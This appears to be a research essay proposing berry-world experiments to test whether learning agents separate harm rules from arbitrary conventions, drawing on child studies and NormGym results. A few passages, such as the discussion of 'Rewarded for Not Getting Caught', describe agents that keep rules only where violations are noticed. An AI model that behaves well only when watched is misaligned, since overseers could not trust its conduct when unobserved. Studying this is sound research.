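The closest existing example of such a panel is the "altar" in *Altared Environments*, a patch in the middle of the map that shows the approved berry color. An agent that steps on it stores the color in a memory slot. Groups with the altar collected more reward than groups under the hidden rule. They also punished violators increasingly often during training, while groups under the hidden rule largely stopped punishing. But the altar showed red throughout the reported experiments, so they don't test whether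 agents would follow a change to green. Agents have no reason to read a permission signal unless it changes during training.

Even a well-trained agent may not distinguish a lifted rule from an absent patrol. If it knows rules only through fines, in both cases it learns only that eating the berry no longer brings a fine. An agent that does distinguish them could show it in how it treats others. If it punishes violators, it should stop punishing them for eating the berry when the rule is lifted, but continue when only the patrol is gone. This would be better evidence that it separates the two cases than whether it eats the berry itself.

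### When an agent abstains

A simple inequality shows what the tests should find. An agent that weighs costs against gains leaves a taboo berry alone when

$$p\,s+w\,h>b.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a sanction, $s$ is its size, $h$ is the victim's loss, $w$ is the weight the agent gives that loss, and $b$ is the agent's gain from the act. For the arbitrary rule, $h$ is 0, so only the sanction deters the agent.

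Let $b=4$ be the value of a berry and $s=35$ the penalty, as in Köster and colleagues' game, and suppose that a harmful berry reduces its victim's reward by $h=10$. The table gives the left side of the inequality for three agents. An agent keeps a rule when this value is above 4.

| Weight on the victim's loss | Chance of a sanction | Harm rule | Arbitrary rule | Rules the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
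| $w=0.5$ | 0.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | Both |
| $w=0.5$ | 0 | 5 | 0 | Harm rule only |
| $w=0$ | 0.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | Both |
| $w=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| $w=0.3$ | 0.05 | 4.75 | 1.75 | Harm rule only |
| $w=0.3$ | 0 | 3 | 0 | Neither |

While fines are common, the agents with $w=0.5$ and $w=0$ behave identically. When $p$ falls to 0, the first agent still leaves the harmful berry alone, because it would lose 5 and gain only 4 by eating it. The second agent breaks both rules.

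The agent with $w=0.3$ shows why experimenters should test small chances of a sanction as well as zero. It gives some weight to the victim, but not enough to outweigh a gain of 4 when there are no fines. At $p=0$ it behaves just like an agent that ignores victims, but at $p=0.05$ it keeps only the harm rule. An agent keeps a harm rule without any enforcement only if $w$ is greater than $b/h$, which is 0.4 here. In the proposed berry world, where eating a taboo berry earns 2 extra points and the victim loses 6, the threshold is one third.

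Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training by reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to avoid, which affects the agent's behavior only where someone notices the violation. The term $p\,s$ is such a penalty. But the agent with $w=0.5$ is also only weighing gains against losses, and it would eat the harmful berry if the gain rose from 4 to 6. Passing the test means that the agent's restraint doesn't depend on sanctions, though a large enough reward may still override it.

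*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes a similar measure for people, in which motivation to follow a norm is more intrinsic the less compliance depends on outside reward. By this measure, a person can be intrinsically committed to a ritual that helps no one, so the measure is informative about morality only when it is used to compare two rules.

### Compliance out of habit

An agent acts on the sanction it has learned to expect, which may differ from the true chance of being fined. When fines stop, the true chance drops to zero immediately, but the agent's behavior changes only if it can see that something is different or learns from experience. An agent that has given up blue berries gets no such experience. Its continued compliance then looks like authority independence, which is the main way the test could give a false positive.

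An agent can take a long time to discover that the fines have ended. Suppose it gets 20 chances per episode to eat a blue berry and still eats one on 1 percent of them through random exploration. It then eats one about every five episodes. The patrol used to catch only half of all violations, so a single berry without a fine is weak evidence that the fines have ended. Under the old patrol, five in a row would go unfined about 3 percent of the time ($0.5^5$), and the agent needs about 25 episodes to eat that many. A neural network that adjusts in small steps may need far longer.

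A habit that is equally strong for both rules leaves the contrast score at zero, but an unequal habit can distort it. An agent that tries red berries half as often as blue ones takes twice as long to find out that eating red ones carries no penalty, and until then the harm rule appears to hold up better.

Agents could also notice the change by watching others break the rule without a penalty, but even language models make little use of this evidence. In the NormGym experiments, Li and colleagues found that models' beliefs about a hidden norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents acted without a penalty. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it must not move within a distance of six of an agent from another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but revised this belief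 only after it was penalized for one of its own moves.

Penalties can also make an agent do less of everything. Li and colleagues trained standard reinforcement learners from scratch for a million steps, with a separate learner for each norm. One type of learner reached only 10.7 percent of its goals when penalized for violations and collisions, but reached all of them without those penalties, so the task was easy. The penalties had probably discouraged it from acting much. Such an agent would still break few rules after enforcement ended, whatever it had learned about the norm. In the berry world, experimenters can check for this by counting the ordinary berries each agent eats.

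To tell a habit from a lasting response, experimenters can run each test on two sets of copies of the same agents, one that keeps learning and one that is frozen. The frozen copies' policy can't change, so they can react only to what they observe, such as a missing patrol or a lit panel. When the patrol stays but its fines silently stop, the frozen copies have almost nothing to react to, so their violation rates should barely move. If those rates do move, something else in the setup has changed. The agents also need earlier experience of a map without a patrol, gained with the practice colors, because otherwise an empty map might just confuse them.

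In the other copies, learning continues, and researchers plot how fast compliance declines. Psychologists call the decline of a learned response after its reinforcement ends *extinction*. Agents that break a rule more often learn sooner that the fines have stopped, so a plot against time alone would be misleading. Researchers therefore also plot compliance against the number of berries eaten without a fine, which shows how much compliance with each rule persists after the same amount of evidence.

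The yellow and white berries never carried a fine, so once the fines are gone, red berries have the same consequences as yellow ones, and blue the same as white. Agents that keep learning should therefore end up eating red about as often as yellow and blue about as often as white. If they eat yellow berries freely, they will eventually lose their restraint toward red, however slowly. If they give enough weight to the victim's loss, they will leave both red and yellow alone, and the curve for red will stay low.

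Experimenters can also override an agent's choices until it has eaten, say, 50 red and 50 blue berries without a fine, and then let it choose again. If it still avoids only the red ones, the reason can't be that it has tested the rule against red berries less than the rule against blue ones.

### Could an arbitrary rule become unconditional?

Habit is a nuisance in the experiment, but it might also be part of why people regard some rules as moral. According to Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, people who think a new law misguided may at first obey it only when a potential enforcer is near. After enough repetition the rule "consolidates", moving from explicit memory into the automatic processes that produce behavior, and people may then follow it even when they are alone. Leibo and colleagues compare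 this with a vegetarian, who doesn't normally choose different food on learning that meat is on sale. They argue that people come to understand their most consolidated moral norms as unconditional, and other norms as conditional on what others expect.

On Turiel's account, people judge hitting wrong even when authorities permit it because it hurts someone, so extra practice with a dress code should not make them judge violations of it the same way. If persistence depends instead on how well training has consolidated a rule, learning agents should follow a heavily trained arbitrary rule after enforcement ends as reliably as they follow a harm rule, and they should stop following a harm rule that had little training. Overtraining the arbitrary rule in some populations and the harm rule in others would test this.

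| Rule and training | Prediction if harm matters | Prediction if consolidation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rule, brief | Survives | Collapses |
| Harm rule, long | Survives | Survives |
| Arbitrary rule, brief | Collapses | Collapses |
| Arbitrary rule, long | Collapses | Survives |

The predictions differ for the briefly trained harm rule and the overtrained arbitrary rule, so these are the informative cases. Brief training must still be long enough for agents to learn the rule, or there will be no learned behavior that could persist. More training steps may not give an agent more practice, since an agent that has stopped eating blue berries is no longer fined for eating them. The experimenter could keep the rule in use by moving the agents to new maps and sometimes making blue berries more valuable.

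Leibo and colleagues theorize that in people, consolidation moves a rule from one memory system in the brain to another. A small reinforcement learner stores everything it learns in the same network weights from the start. If the prediction failed, that would therefore be stronger evidence against habit as an explanation for these agents' behavior than against the theory of human norms. Leibo and colleagues also leave open whether some norms, such as those that minimize harm, are less arbitrary than others.

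### An agent that keeps enforcing old rules

A rule could also outlast its authority because agents keep punishing one another for breaking it. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents could do this. Their Classifier Norm Model gives an ordinary reinforcement learner a classifier that predicts what the group punishes and a built-in reward for punishing in line with those predictions.

The classifier learns from public records of punishment. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the record includes what the potential punisher saw, $c$, and whether it fired, with $z=1$ for a zap and $z=0$ for none. From $c$ the classifier computes a probability $\Psi(c)$ that the agent would fire. Over $M$ such occasions, training reduces the loss

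$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\left[-z\log\Psi(c)-(1-z)\log\bigl(1-\Psi(c)\bigr)\right].$$

The loss is small when the classifier gives a high probability to what happened. If it predicts a zap with probability 0.9, the sum grows by about 0.1 if the zap happens and by about 2.3 if it doesn't.

The built-in reward, or *pseudoreward*, depends on the classifier's prediction for the agent's present situation:

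$$\Omega=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if the agent zaps and }\Psi\geq 0.5\\-\beta & \text{if the agent zaps and }\Psi<0.5\\0 & \text{if it does not zap.}\end{cases}$$

In most experiments $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so agents lost more for a mistaken zap than they gained for a correct one. Agents get no pseudoreward for following a rule themselves. They learn to comply because the first zap freezes them for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterward deducts 10 points and removes them from the game for a while.

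Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games, Allelopathic Harvest and a version of Clean Up. In the first, half of the 16 agents preferred red berries and the other half preferred green. In the second, apples grow well only if agents clean up more of one type of pollution than of the other. In both games, the group does best if its members share the work and agree on which kind to do. An agent's color shows others what work it has done recently, and gray usually means it has been eating without working.

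In 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, groups with the new design coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners. They zapped about as much as ordinary learners in the berry game and more in the cleaning game, so the gains did not come from punishing less. The choice of norm depended partly on chance, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early planting and punishing had happened to favor blue.

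The researchers then changed parts of the design in the cleaning game. Agents whose classifiers learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with access to all punishments. Making $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal reduced the group's earnings slightly. The largest effect came from letting the classifier learn throughout training, instead of freezing it after 50 or 100 million steps as in the standard design. Earnings rose at first and then fell quickly. One explanation the researchers suggest is that successful punishment removes the examples the classifier needs. Once agents stop doing something, the classifier may stop predicting that the group disapproves of it, and the behavior returns.

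Freezing solves that problem but could keep a rule in force after its purpose has gone. In a version of the berry world where firing carries no penalty, suppose an outside reward for punishing violators starts both taboos. If the experimenter withdrew that reward after the classifiers froze, the agents would still receive the pseudoreward for zapping anyone who had eaten a red or blue berry, so the chance of punishment would stay high and both rules would survive. A permission panel that first appeared after the freeze would not change the classifier's output either. Disabling the beam would end enforcement, and so would hiding the colors that identify violators, since the classifier works from a single image.

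Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but the design strongly suggests a contrast score near zero. For these agents, an act is a transgression only because the group punished similar acts in the past. If the group punished red and blue equally, the victim's loss would not help the classifier separate them. The harm rule and the arbitrary rule would outlast the authority that introduced them for equally long, so an observer who looked only at the harm rule might mistake its persistence for a moral response.

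*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a similar risk outside the laboratory. Designers may train robots on examples of acceptable behavior, such as children's stories, that reflect norms from ten or twenty years ago. Robots that can't discard those norms may help keep them going.

### Conventions that people refuse to change

People also hold on to some conventions after an authority has lifted them. In *No Fair!*, most four-year-olds said that breaking a convention would not be okay even if the teacher allowed it. The figure was 64 percent for conventional violations, 68 percent for unequal sharing and 70 percent for other moral violations, and the differences were not statistically reliable (p = 0.218). On this question alone, the children did not show the distinction that many earlier studies found by about that age. They may have thought that a teacher had no right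 to change the rule, or they may have answered about the rule they knew without registering the hypothetical permission, much as an agent might not notice that fines have ended.

It also matters who changes the rule. Nobes and Pawson (2003) asked children about rules that adults or other children had invented, and varied who broke or changed them. Participants found it less acceptable for a child to change a rule than for an adult to do so, and they considered a child changing an adult's rule almost as illegitimate as changing a moral rule. A convention can therefore look like a moral rule in an experiment if the person who tries to lift it lacks the authority to do so.

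Small children don't need an authority to accept a convention. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose items for a pretend tea party and then heard someone endorse different ones. They switched more often when the speaker described what people always do than when the speaker stated a personal preference, whether the speaker was an adult or another child. Even for conventions, though, they conformed only 28 percent of the time.

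For learning agents, the closest equivalent of a speaker's authority is how reliable a signal has been. An experimenter could train agents with one panel that always signals an end to fines and another that is still followed by fines half the time. If agents eat blue berries when the reliable panel lights up but not when the other does, they have understood permission and doubt the second panel. If they avoid blue berries under both panels but freely eat other permitted berries, their continued avoidance is tied to the arbitrary rule itself.

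## Generality: moving agents between groups with different rules

Turiel tested generality by asking children whether an act that is wrong here would also be wrong somewhere else. Children can answer about a school in another country without going there, but a learning agent has to be moved into a new group to be tested. The agent first learns the rules of several groups. It then enters a new one, and the experimenter records how it acts before it gets any feedback there on whether its actions are fined. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with both a harm rule and an arbitrary rule, so the design below is a proposal.

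Interviewers sometimes ask about an act in a distant town without describing the town's rules, and sometimes add that the people there have no rule against it. Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, gives an example from interviews with religious children, who were asked whether it would be right or wrong for members of another religion to steal if that religion had no rules about stealing. Ruling out a local prohibition makes the test more informative, because otherwise an agent that avoids red berries in an unfamiliar group may only be expecting a fine there.

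### Eight training groups and a ninth

For this test, the proposed berry world needs groups, each with its own map, patrol design and identifying border color. During training, agents rotate among eight groups in random order. In every group, red berries take 6 points from a randomly chosen victim and blue berries take none from anyone, but the fines differ between groups. Each group also has a taboo on one harmless color that no other group forbids.

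| Group | Red (harmful) | Blue (harmless) | Local taboo (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Fined | Fined | One color, different in each group |
| 6 | Fined | Not fined | One color, found only here |
| 7 | Not fined | Fined | One color, found only here |
| 8 | Not fined | Not fined | One color, found only here |
| 9 (new) | Not fined | Not fined | None |

The ninth group must not punish the harmful act. If all nine groups fined agents for red berries, a newcomer that kept avoiding them would only be correctly predicting a fine, as a purely selfish agent would.

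However, a newcomer can't respond to the absence of a rule without some sign that the rule is absent. In half of the trials, it should therefore first watch from behind a glass wall as the natives eat berries of every color without being fined. These trials correspond to the question about a place with no rule, and those without the wall to the question about a distant town.

The experimenter also has to control feedback strictly, because the absence of a fine is feedback too. Fines arrive five steps after a violation, so an agent with a memory could notice on the sixth step that no fine had come. Each trial should therefore end when the agent eats its first special berry. The experimenter then restores a saved copy of the agent and starts again from another part of the map. A few hundred first choices give a violation rate for each color, and the contrast score compares these rates with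 those in groups 1 to 5, where both rules were in force.

### Agents that only count

Blue berries are in the design because a simpler version would give a false positive. Suppose an experimenter left them out and compared red berries, forbidden in six of the eight groups, with the local taboos, each forbidden in one. An agent that ignores victims and merely counts groups would put the chance of a rule against red in the new group at 6/8, and the chance of a rule against any one local color at 1/8. Where a rule exists, the expected fine is about 5.7 points, and a special berry is worth 2 points more than an ordinary one. The agent therefore compares

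$$\tfrac{6}{8}\times 5.7\approx 4.3>2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{8}\times 5.7\approx 0.7<2.$$

It avoids red and eats the local color. The harm played no part in this, even though the behavior looks just like a judgment that harm is wrong everywhere and taboos apply only locally. By the same calculation, this agent would avoid any color that at least three of the eight groups forbid.

To fix this, six groups also forbid blue, making an arbitrary rule as widespread as the harm rule. The predictions then differ between agents.

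| Agent | Avoids on arrival | Avoids after watching natives eat everything freely |
|---|---|---|
| Applies every rule it has learned everywhere | Red, blue and all local colors | The same |
| Counts groups, ignores victims | Red and blue | Nothing |
| Counts groups, gives the victim's loss a weight above one third | Red and blue | Red |
| Expects no rules in a new group, ignores victims | Nothing | Nothing |

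Only the agent that gives weight to the victim's loss ends up treating red and blue differently. It should also avoid yellow berries, which are harmful but not forbidden by any group. It will already have left red berries alone in groups 7 and 8, despite many chances to eat them unpunished, so the experimenter can roughly predict the result before the test begins. The experimenter can also add a harmful color that only one group forbids. If newcomers avoid it but eat the harmless local colors, counting how many groups forbid a color can't be the reason.

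People also infer norms from how often they see a behavior. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, participants grew more confident that a group had a norm as the share of behavior consistent with it rose. When nobody deviated, a single example raised their estimate significantly above one half. Children have presumably seen adults object to hitting nearly everywhere they have been, so their belief that it is wrong in a distant town might rest partly on how often they have seen those objections. Telling the child that the town has no rule against hitting guards against this, provided the child accepts the supposition.

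### Strange maps and unrecognized groups

A newcomer may also leave the red berries alone because it is lost. The reinforcement learners in NormGym show that a new map can disrupt behavior. When Li and colleagues trained them without penalties, one type of network reached all its goals on the familiar map but only 23.7 percent of them on new maps. A type better suited to processing images fell from 98.3 to 34.3 percent. Both types had trouble with the task itself, apart from any rules.

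One control puts an old group's border and patrol on an unfamiliar map. If an agent follows the old group's rules there, it can handle new scenery. The number of ordinary berries it eats is a second check.

The agent must also recognize that it has entered a different group. The local taboos test this during training, because an agent that attends to the borders will avoid each of these colors only in the group that forbids it. If it avoids group 3's forbidden color after moving to group 9, it has probably mistaken one group for the other.

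Slow forgetting can produce the same behavior. After a million steps in one group, an agent may keep following all of that group's rules in the next, whether they prohibit something harmful or harmless, until it learns from new experience. Training in long blocks can also erase what a network learned in earlier groups. Rotating agents among groups at random reduces both problems. The experimenter can measure the remaining effect by moving agents between two familiar groups and counting how many berries they eat before their behavior matches the local rules.

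### How well newcomers learn a hidden norm

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether an artificial newcomer can learn a group's rules. The newcomer moves around a small grid laid out as a café and has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. It shares the room with five to nine scripted agents. A hidden norm applies to all of them, and a red X appears for one step on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation and earns 10 for each completed goal. NormGym has 50 norms, grouped into four families.

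| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The line at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents in orange, green and blue shirts use different doors |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. If it is a language model, it also writes down at each step what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. One scripted agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. The model then carries its last stated belief unchanged into six test episodes. Three take place in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout the newcomer hasn't seen, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The main score, joint success, is the percentage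 of episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation.

| Newcomer | Joint success, seen layout | Joint success, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learner, better of two types | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
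| Best human participant for each of 25 norms | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it. The human score is based on the best performance on each norm, so an average person would presumably do worse. The reinforcement learners, which trained with penalties, chose to wait on about 55 percent of steps in the familiar café, and in about a fifth of the episodes they only waited.

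The language models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although violations continued. The models learned mainly from their own violations, whereas human participants mostly said they relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

Further training didn't fix this. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke a norm raised its accuracy on that task from 53.4 to 79.9 percent, but its joint success in the full game stayed at zero. When they also trained it to choose permitted actions, joint success rose to 13.7 percent, but the model still hardly revised its beliefs after observing others.

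A newcomer that watches through the glass wall as natives eat red berries without a fine may learn nothing from it. If so, its later avoidance of red berries isn't evidence of generality. The blue berries again serve as a check. If the newcomer still avoids them after watching, it probably hasn't learned that the new group's rules are different.

Models also inferred rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 percent of the separate rules had no basis in the norm or the instructions. In another test, Li and colleagues gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms tested but did worse on the two that closed off a door. In one of these cases, it interpreted the pauses as rules about lining up and giving way. Natives in the ninth group should therefore have no conspicuous habits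 that a newcomer could mistake for a taboo.

All 50 norms in NormGym are arbitrary, so it doesn't test the moral–conventional distinction. Its transfer test changes the layout but keeps the norm the same, so it corresponds to the control for strange scenery. Testing generality would mean moving a newcomer from one community to another with different norms.

In the current environment, an agent that walks into an occupied cell pushes the occupant aside, which is much like Turiel's example of pushing a child off a swing. The pusher now loses 5 points. If the pushed agent lost them instead, some communities could forbid pushing and others could allow it. This version would be more informative with agents trained from scratch, because language models have read a lot about pushing people and their restraint might come from that reading rather than from the game.

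### Inferring a group's rules from what its members do

Learning by observation is possible if the designer builds in more structure. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, define a *norm-augmented Markov game*, in which agents have beliefs about a list of possible norms. Each norm $\nu$ is a function that looks at a history of behavior $h$ and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. An agent is also given a cost $C_i(\nu)$ for breaking each norm. Written one norm at a time, its reward becomes

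$$R_i'=R_i-\sum_{\nu}P_i(\nu\mid h)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h),$$

where $R_i$ is its ordinary reward and $P_i(\nu\mid h)$ is the probability it gives to the norm being in force. The more certain the agent is of a norm, the more a violation costs it, even if nobody punishes violations.

The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever it sees another agent take an action $a$ in state $s$:

$$P(\nu\mid a,s)\propto \pi(a\mid s,\nu)\,P(\nu).$$

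The term $\pi(a\mid s,\nu)$ is the probability of the action if the other agent were pursuing its own interests while respecting the norm. An agent that walks past an apple it could easily have eaten therefore provides evidence of a rule against eating it. The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, and it updates its belief about each norm separately, to keep the calculation manageable.

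Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a world of apple fields beside a river that gradually becomes polluted. A learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, including an obligation for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 percent polluted. The learner considered 68 possible norms and, after 300 steps, had acquired 83 percent of those in force, whereas earlier reinforcement learners needed millions of steps to learn norms from sanctions. But only 32 percent of the norms it believed in were real. Regular cleaning kept the river fairly clean, so no agent ever moved while the river was more than 55 percent polluted, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. In the ninth group, a color that grows only in a remote corner could seem taboo for the same reason.

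An invented example shows what such a learner would do behind the glass wall. Suppose it arrives believing that the chance of a rule against red is 6/8, or odds of 3 to 1. It expects natives to eat a red berry within reach 5 percent of the time if they have the rule and 60 percent of the time if they don't. After it sees one native eat one, the odds become

$$3\times\frac{0.05}{0.60}=0.25,$$

which is a probability of 20 percent. A second red berry brings it down to about 2 percent. The numbers are the same for blue, so this learner would give up both rules before eating anything itself.

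Increasing the penalty term $C_i(\nu)$ for violating the harm rule would not change this much, because the term is multiplied by the probability that the norm is in force and so shrinks along with the agent's belief. The agent would go on avoiding red berries only if the victim's loss counted in $R_i$, which doesn't depend on what the locals permit. An agent built this way would pass the test of generality because its reward includes the victim's loss, not because it believes in a rule that holds everywhere.

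### Judging what other agents do

A child who thinks hitting would be wrong in another country is judging how people there behave, rather than deciding how to behave when visiting. The closest behavioral equivalent is whether an agent sanctions others. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) measured something similar in 64 three-year-olds in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator’s group affiliation*.

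Each child joined a group called the Daxos with an experimenter and a puppet named Max, and all three had matching bracelets. Another puppet, Henri, had a French accent and a different bracelet, and said he was a Fendi from far away. The experimenter demonstrated an action and turned away, and then one of the puppets did something else. For half of the children, the puppet played a game differently, such as by tilting a board to make a block slide instead of pushing it as the experimenter had. For the other half, the puppet destroyed something the experimenter had made, such as by tearing up a drawing. Each child saw the same puppet perform four such acts, and there were 16 children in each of the four conditions. The researchers counted how many of the four acts each child protested against. They then repeated the game conditions with 32 other children.

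| What the puppet did | Mean protests against a group member | Mean protests against an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Played the game differently | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Destroyed the experimenter's work | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Played the game differently (follow-up) | 2.06 | 0.75 |

The difference was significant for the games (p = 0.002, and p = 0.01 in the follow-up) but not for the destruction (p = 0.92). Thirteen of the 16 children protested at least once when Max broke a game rule, and only six did when Henri broke one. For destruction, 11 of 16 protested with either puppet. The children corrected Henri as often as Max when he used an object in a way that couldn't work, so fear of Henri alone doesn't explain the difference. In the follow-up, the outsider had no foreign accent and the experimenter no longer introduced the game with "We do it like this!", so neither explains the result.

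The study is good evidence that three-year-olds limit game rules to their own group. The evidence that they apply the harm rule equally to everyone is less precise. Scores varied so much that, with 16 children per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of one protest in four. The comparison also has the frequency confound, because the children had learned the game rules only minutes earlier, from one person, but had probably heard for years that they mustn't break other people's things. Interview studies cited by Schmidt and colleagues had found that some six- and seven-year-olds didn't accept breaches of convention even by outsiders.

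The equivalent test for learning agents needs a home group in which each agent spends most of its training, a body color that shows membership, and a beam for punishing others. The experimenter then varies whether a native or an outsider eats the berry, and where.

| | In the agent's home group | In the new group |
|---|---|---|
| **Violator from the home group** | Any rule could apply | A rule that applies to members wherever they go |
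| **Violator from the new group** | A rule that applies to anyone who visits | Only a general rule |

A convention can apply to a group's members or to everyone in a place. Most children accepted it when Henri broke the game rule among the Daxos, so they seem to have treated the rule as applying only to members. A rule about which side of the road to drive on, however, applies to visitors too. Only the lower right cell tests generality, because an agent that punishes natives of the new group for eating red berries, but not blue ones, is applying the harm rule to strangers in their own territory.

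An agent may also punish for other reasons, though. If it might be the next victim, it has a selfish reason to stop others from eating red berries, so it should watch from a place where it can't lose points. If hitting violators earned points during training, it may fire at any target that used to earn them. Loyalty could also distort the results. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children* predicted that children would find it harder to report a thief from their own group. An agent has no loyalty unless it learns some in training, but it might learn to spare its companions because they shoot back.

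### When a harm rule covers only the group

Schmidt and colleagues varied the group of the puppet that did the damage, but the victim was always the experimenter, a Daxo. They left open whether children would protest as much on behalf of an outsider. Other research suggests that protection from harm can be weaker for outsiders.

- Infants of 18 months expect people not to harm members of their own group without provocation, but have no such expectation about outsiders, according to research cited in *Young Children’s Conceptualisations of Kindness*.
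- In *The Development of Intergroup Cooperation*, children gave unpleasant items to a child from another group more often than to one from their own. The tendency was strongest among boys. When the task was about fairness, they treated the two groups alike.
- Jordan and colleagues, in *Norm enforcement is biased from its emergence* (2014), found that eight-year-olds punished selfish outsiders more harshly than selfish members of their own group, but were equally willing to punish on behalf of victims from either group.

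The form of harm also matters. In a study described in *Group norms and moral development*, group membership did not affect how children judged intentional physical aggression, but it did bias their judgments of other kinds, such as damaging someone's relationships. People may be most impartial when judging simple hitting, the case Turiel used.

An agent could learn a harm rule with the same limit. If the patrol in its home group fines agents for eating red berries only when the victim is a member, the agent may learn to avoid them only when a member could lose points. In the ninth group all the possible victims are strangers, so it would eat red berries as freely as blue ones and appear to have no harm rule. The experimenter can detect this by sending some companions from the home group with the agent and running separate trials in which only companions, or only natives, can be victims.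 An agent that avoids red berries only when companions can be victims has a harm rule that still protects members of its home group in a new setting but does not extend to strangers.

### Rules that bind only believers

People may think that no authority can change a rule and still think it applies only to their own group. In Nucci and Turiel (1993), *God's Word, Religious Rules*, 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 judged four moral rules and seven non-moral rules of their religion. In a second study, 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children answered similar questions. The children thought that religious authorities could not change the moral rules or some of the non-moral ones, but that only the moral rules applied to people outside the religion. According to Kunzman, more than 90 percent of the children in this line of research held that moral transgressions were wrong even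 for people whose religion had no rule about them.

Etiquette can produce the same combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2002 experiment by Shaun Nichols in which American college students judged a breach of etiquette wrong whatever the authorities said, but did not judge it wrong everywhere. Davis, O'Neill and colleagues found that Mormon and Muslim participants treated the norms of their religion as moral, while Jewish participants did not.

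A learning agent could end up with such a profile without anything like religious commitment. If it has learned to avoid blue berries whenever it sees its home group's border, it will keep avoiding them at home after the patrol leaves, but will eat them as soon as it sees a different border. Removing the enforcer would make the rule look independent of authority, and only moving the agent to another group would show that it follows the rule only at home.

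An agent might also treat a rule as general because it assumes that the authority behind the rule applies everywhere. Kunzman discusses an 11-year-old Mennonite boy, Sam, who said that stealing was wrong because God had forbidden it and "that goes for everybody". But Sam also thought stealing would be wrong even if God had said nothing about it. If the same patrol appeared in all eight training groups, an agent might similarly expect it in the ninth, so each group's patrol should look different. The experimenter could then train other agents with the same patrol in every group and give them the same test. If only those agents kept avoiding red berries in the new group, they would be responding to how far the patrol's authority seemed to extend rather than to the harm.

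## Seriousness: grading sanctions and pricing violations

Interviewers usually measure seriousness by asking for a number. In *Scoring Moral-Conventional Task*, a scoring sheet from the British twin study TEDS, a child rates how bad it is for a boy to do something from 1 to 10. The interviewer separately records whether the child thinks the act would be okay if there were no rule, or if the teacher said anyone could do it. A child could rate hitting and wearing pajamas as equally bad but answer the other questions differently for each.

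A learning agent can't rate how serious a violation is, but we can instead measure how heavily it punishes others for the violation and how much reward it takes to make it commit the violation itself. The berry-world designs below are proposals.

### Fines received and fines imposed

The experimenters set the fines an agent receives in training, so only any fines it later chooses to impose on others can show how it ranks the two rules.

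Suppose the patrol fines agents 24 points for red berries, which hurt a victim, and 12 for blue ones, which don't. If the agents later punish red twice as heavily as blue, they may only have copied the patrol. The test would then be circular, because it would measure the experimenters' view of harm.

The remedy is to keep the fines for both rules equal on average in training. The patrol should draw each fine at random from 6, 12 and 18 points, regardless of which taboo berry the agent ate. The average is still 12, and agents can't infer the rule from the size of a fine. Varying the fines also lets agents learn what smaller and larger ones do, which they couldn't if every fine were exactly 12 points.

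At test, an agent takes over the patrol's job and can impose no fine or a weak, medium or strong one. As with the permission panel, it needs to have practiced this on other taboo colors, half of them harmful.

A purely selfish enforcer will choose whichever option earns it the most reward. If strong fines earn the most, it will impose them for every violation. If all the options earn the same, its choice may reflect only an accident of training. The choice is informative only if the enforcer loses more reward as the fine gets larger. Otherwise, an agent that wants to stop violations has no reason to impose less than the maximum. The enforcer must also gain something from punishing, or it will avoid the loss by never punishing.

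According to Neuroscience News' *Children More Willing to Punish if the Wrongdoer Is ‘Taught a Lesson’*, a Yale study found that children as young as four make personal sacrifices to punish wrongdoers, especially if they believe the punishment will teach a lesson. A learning agent could also punish to prevent later violations.

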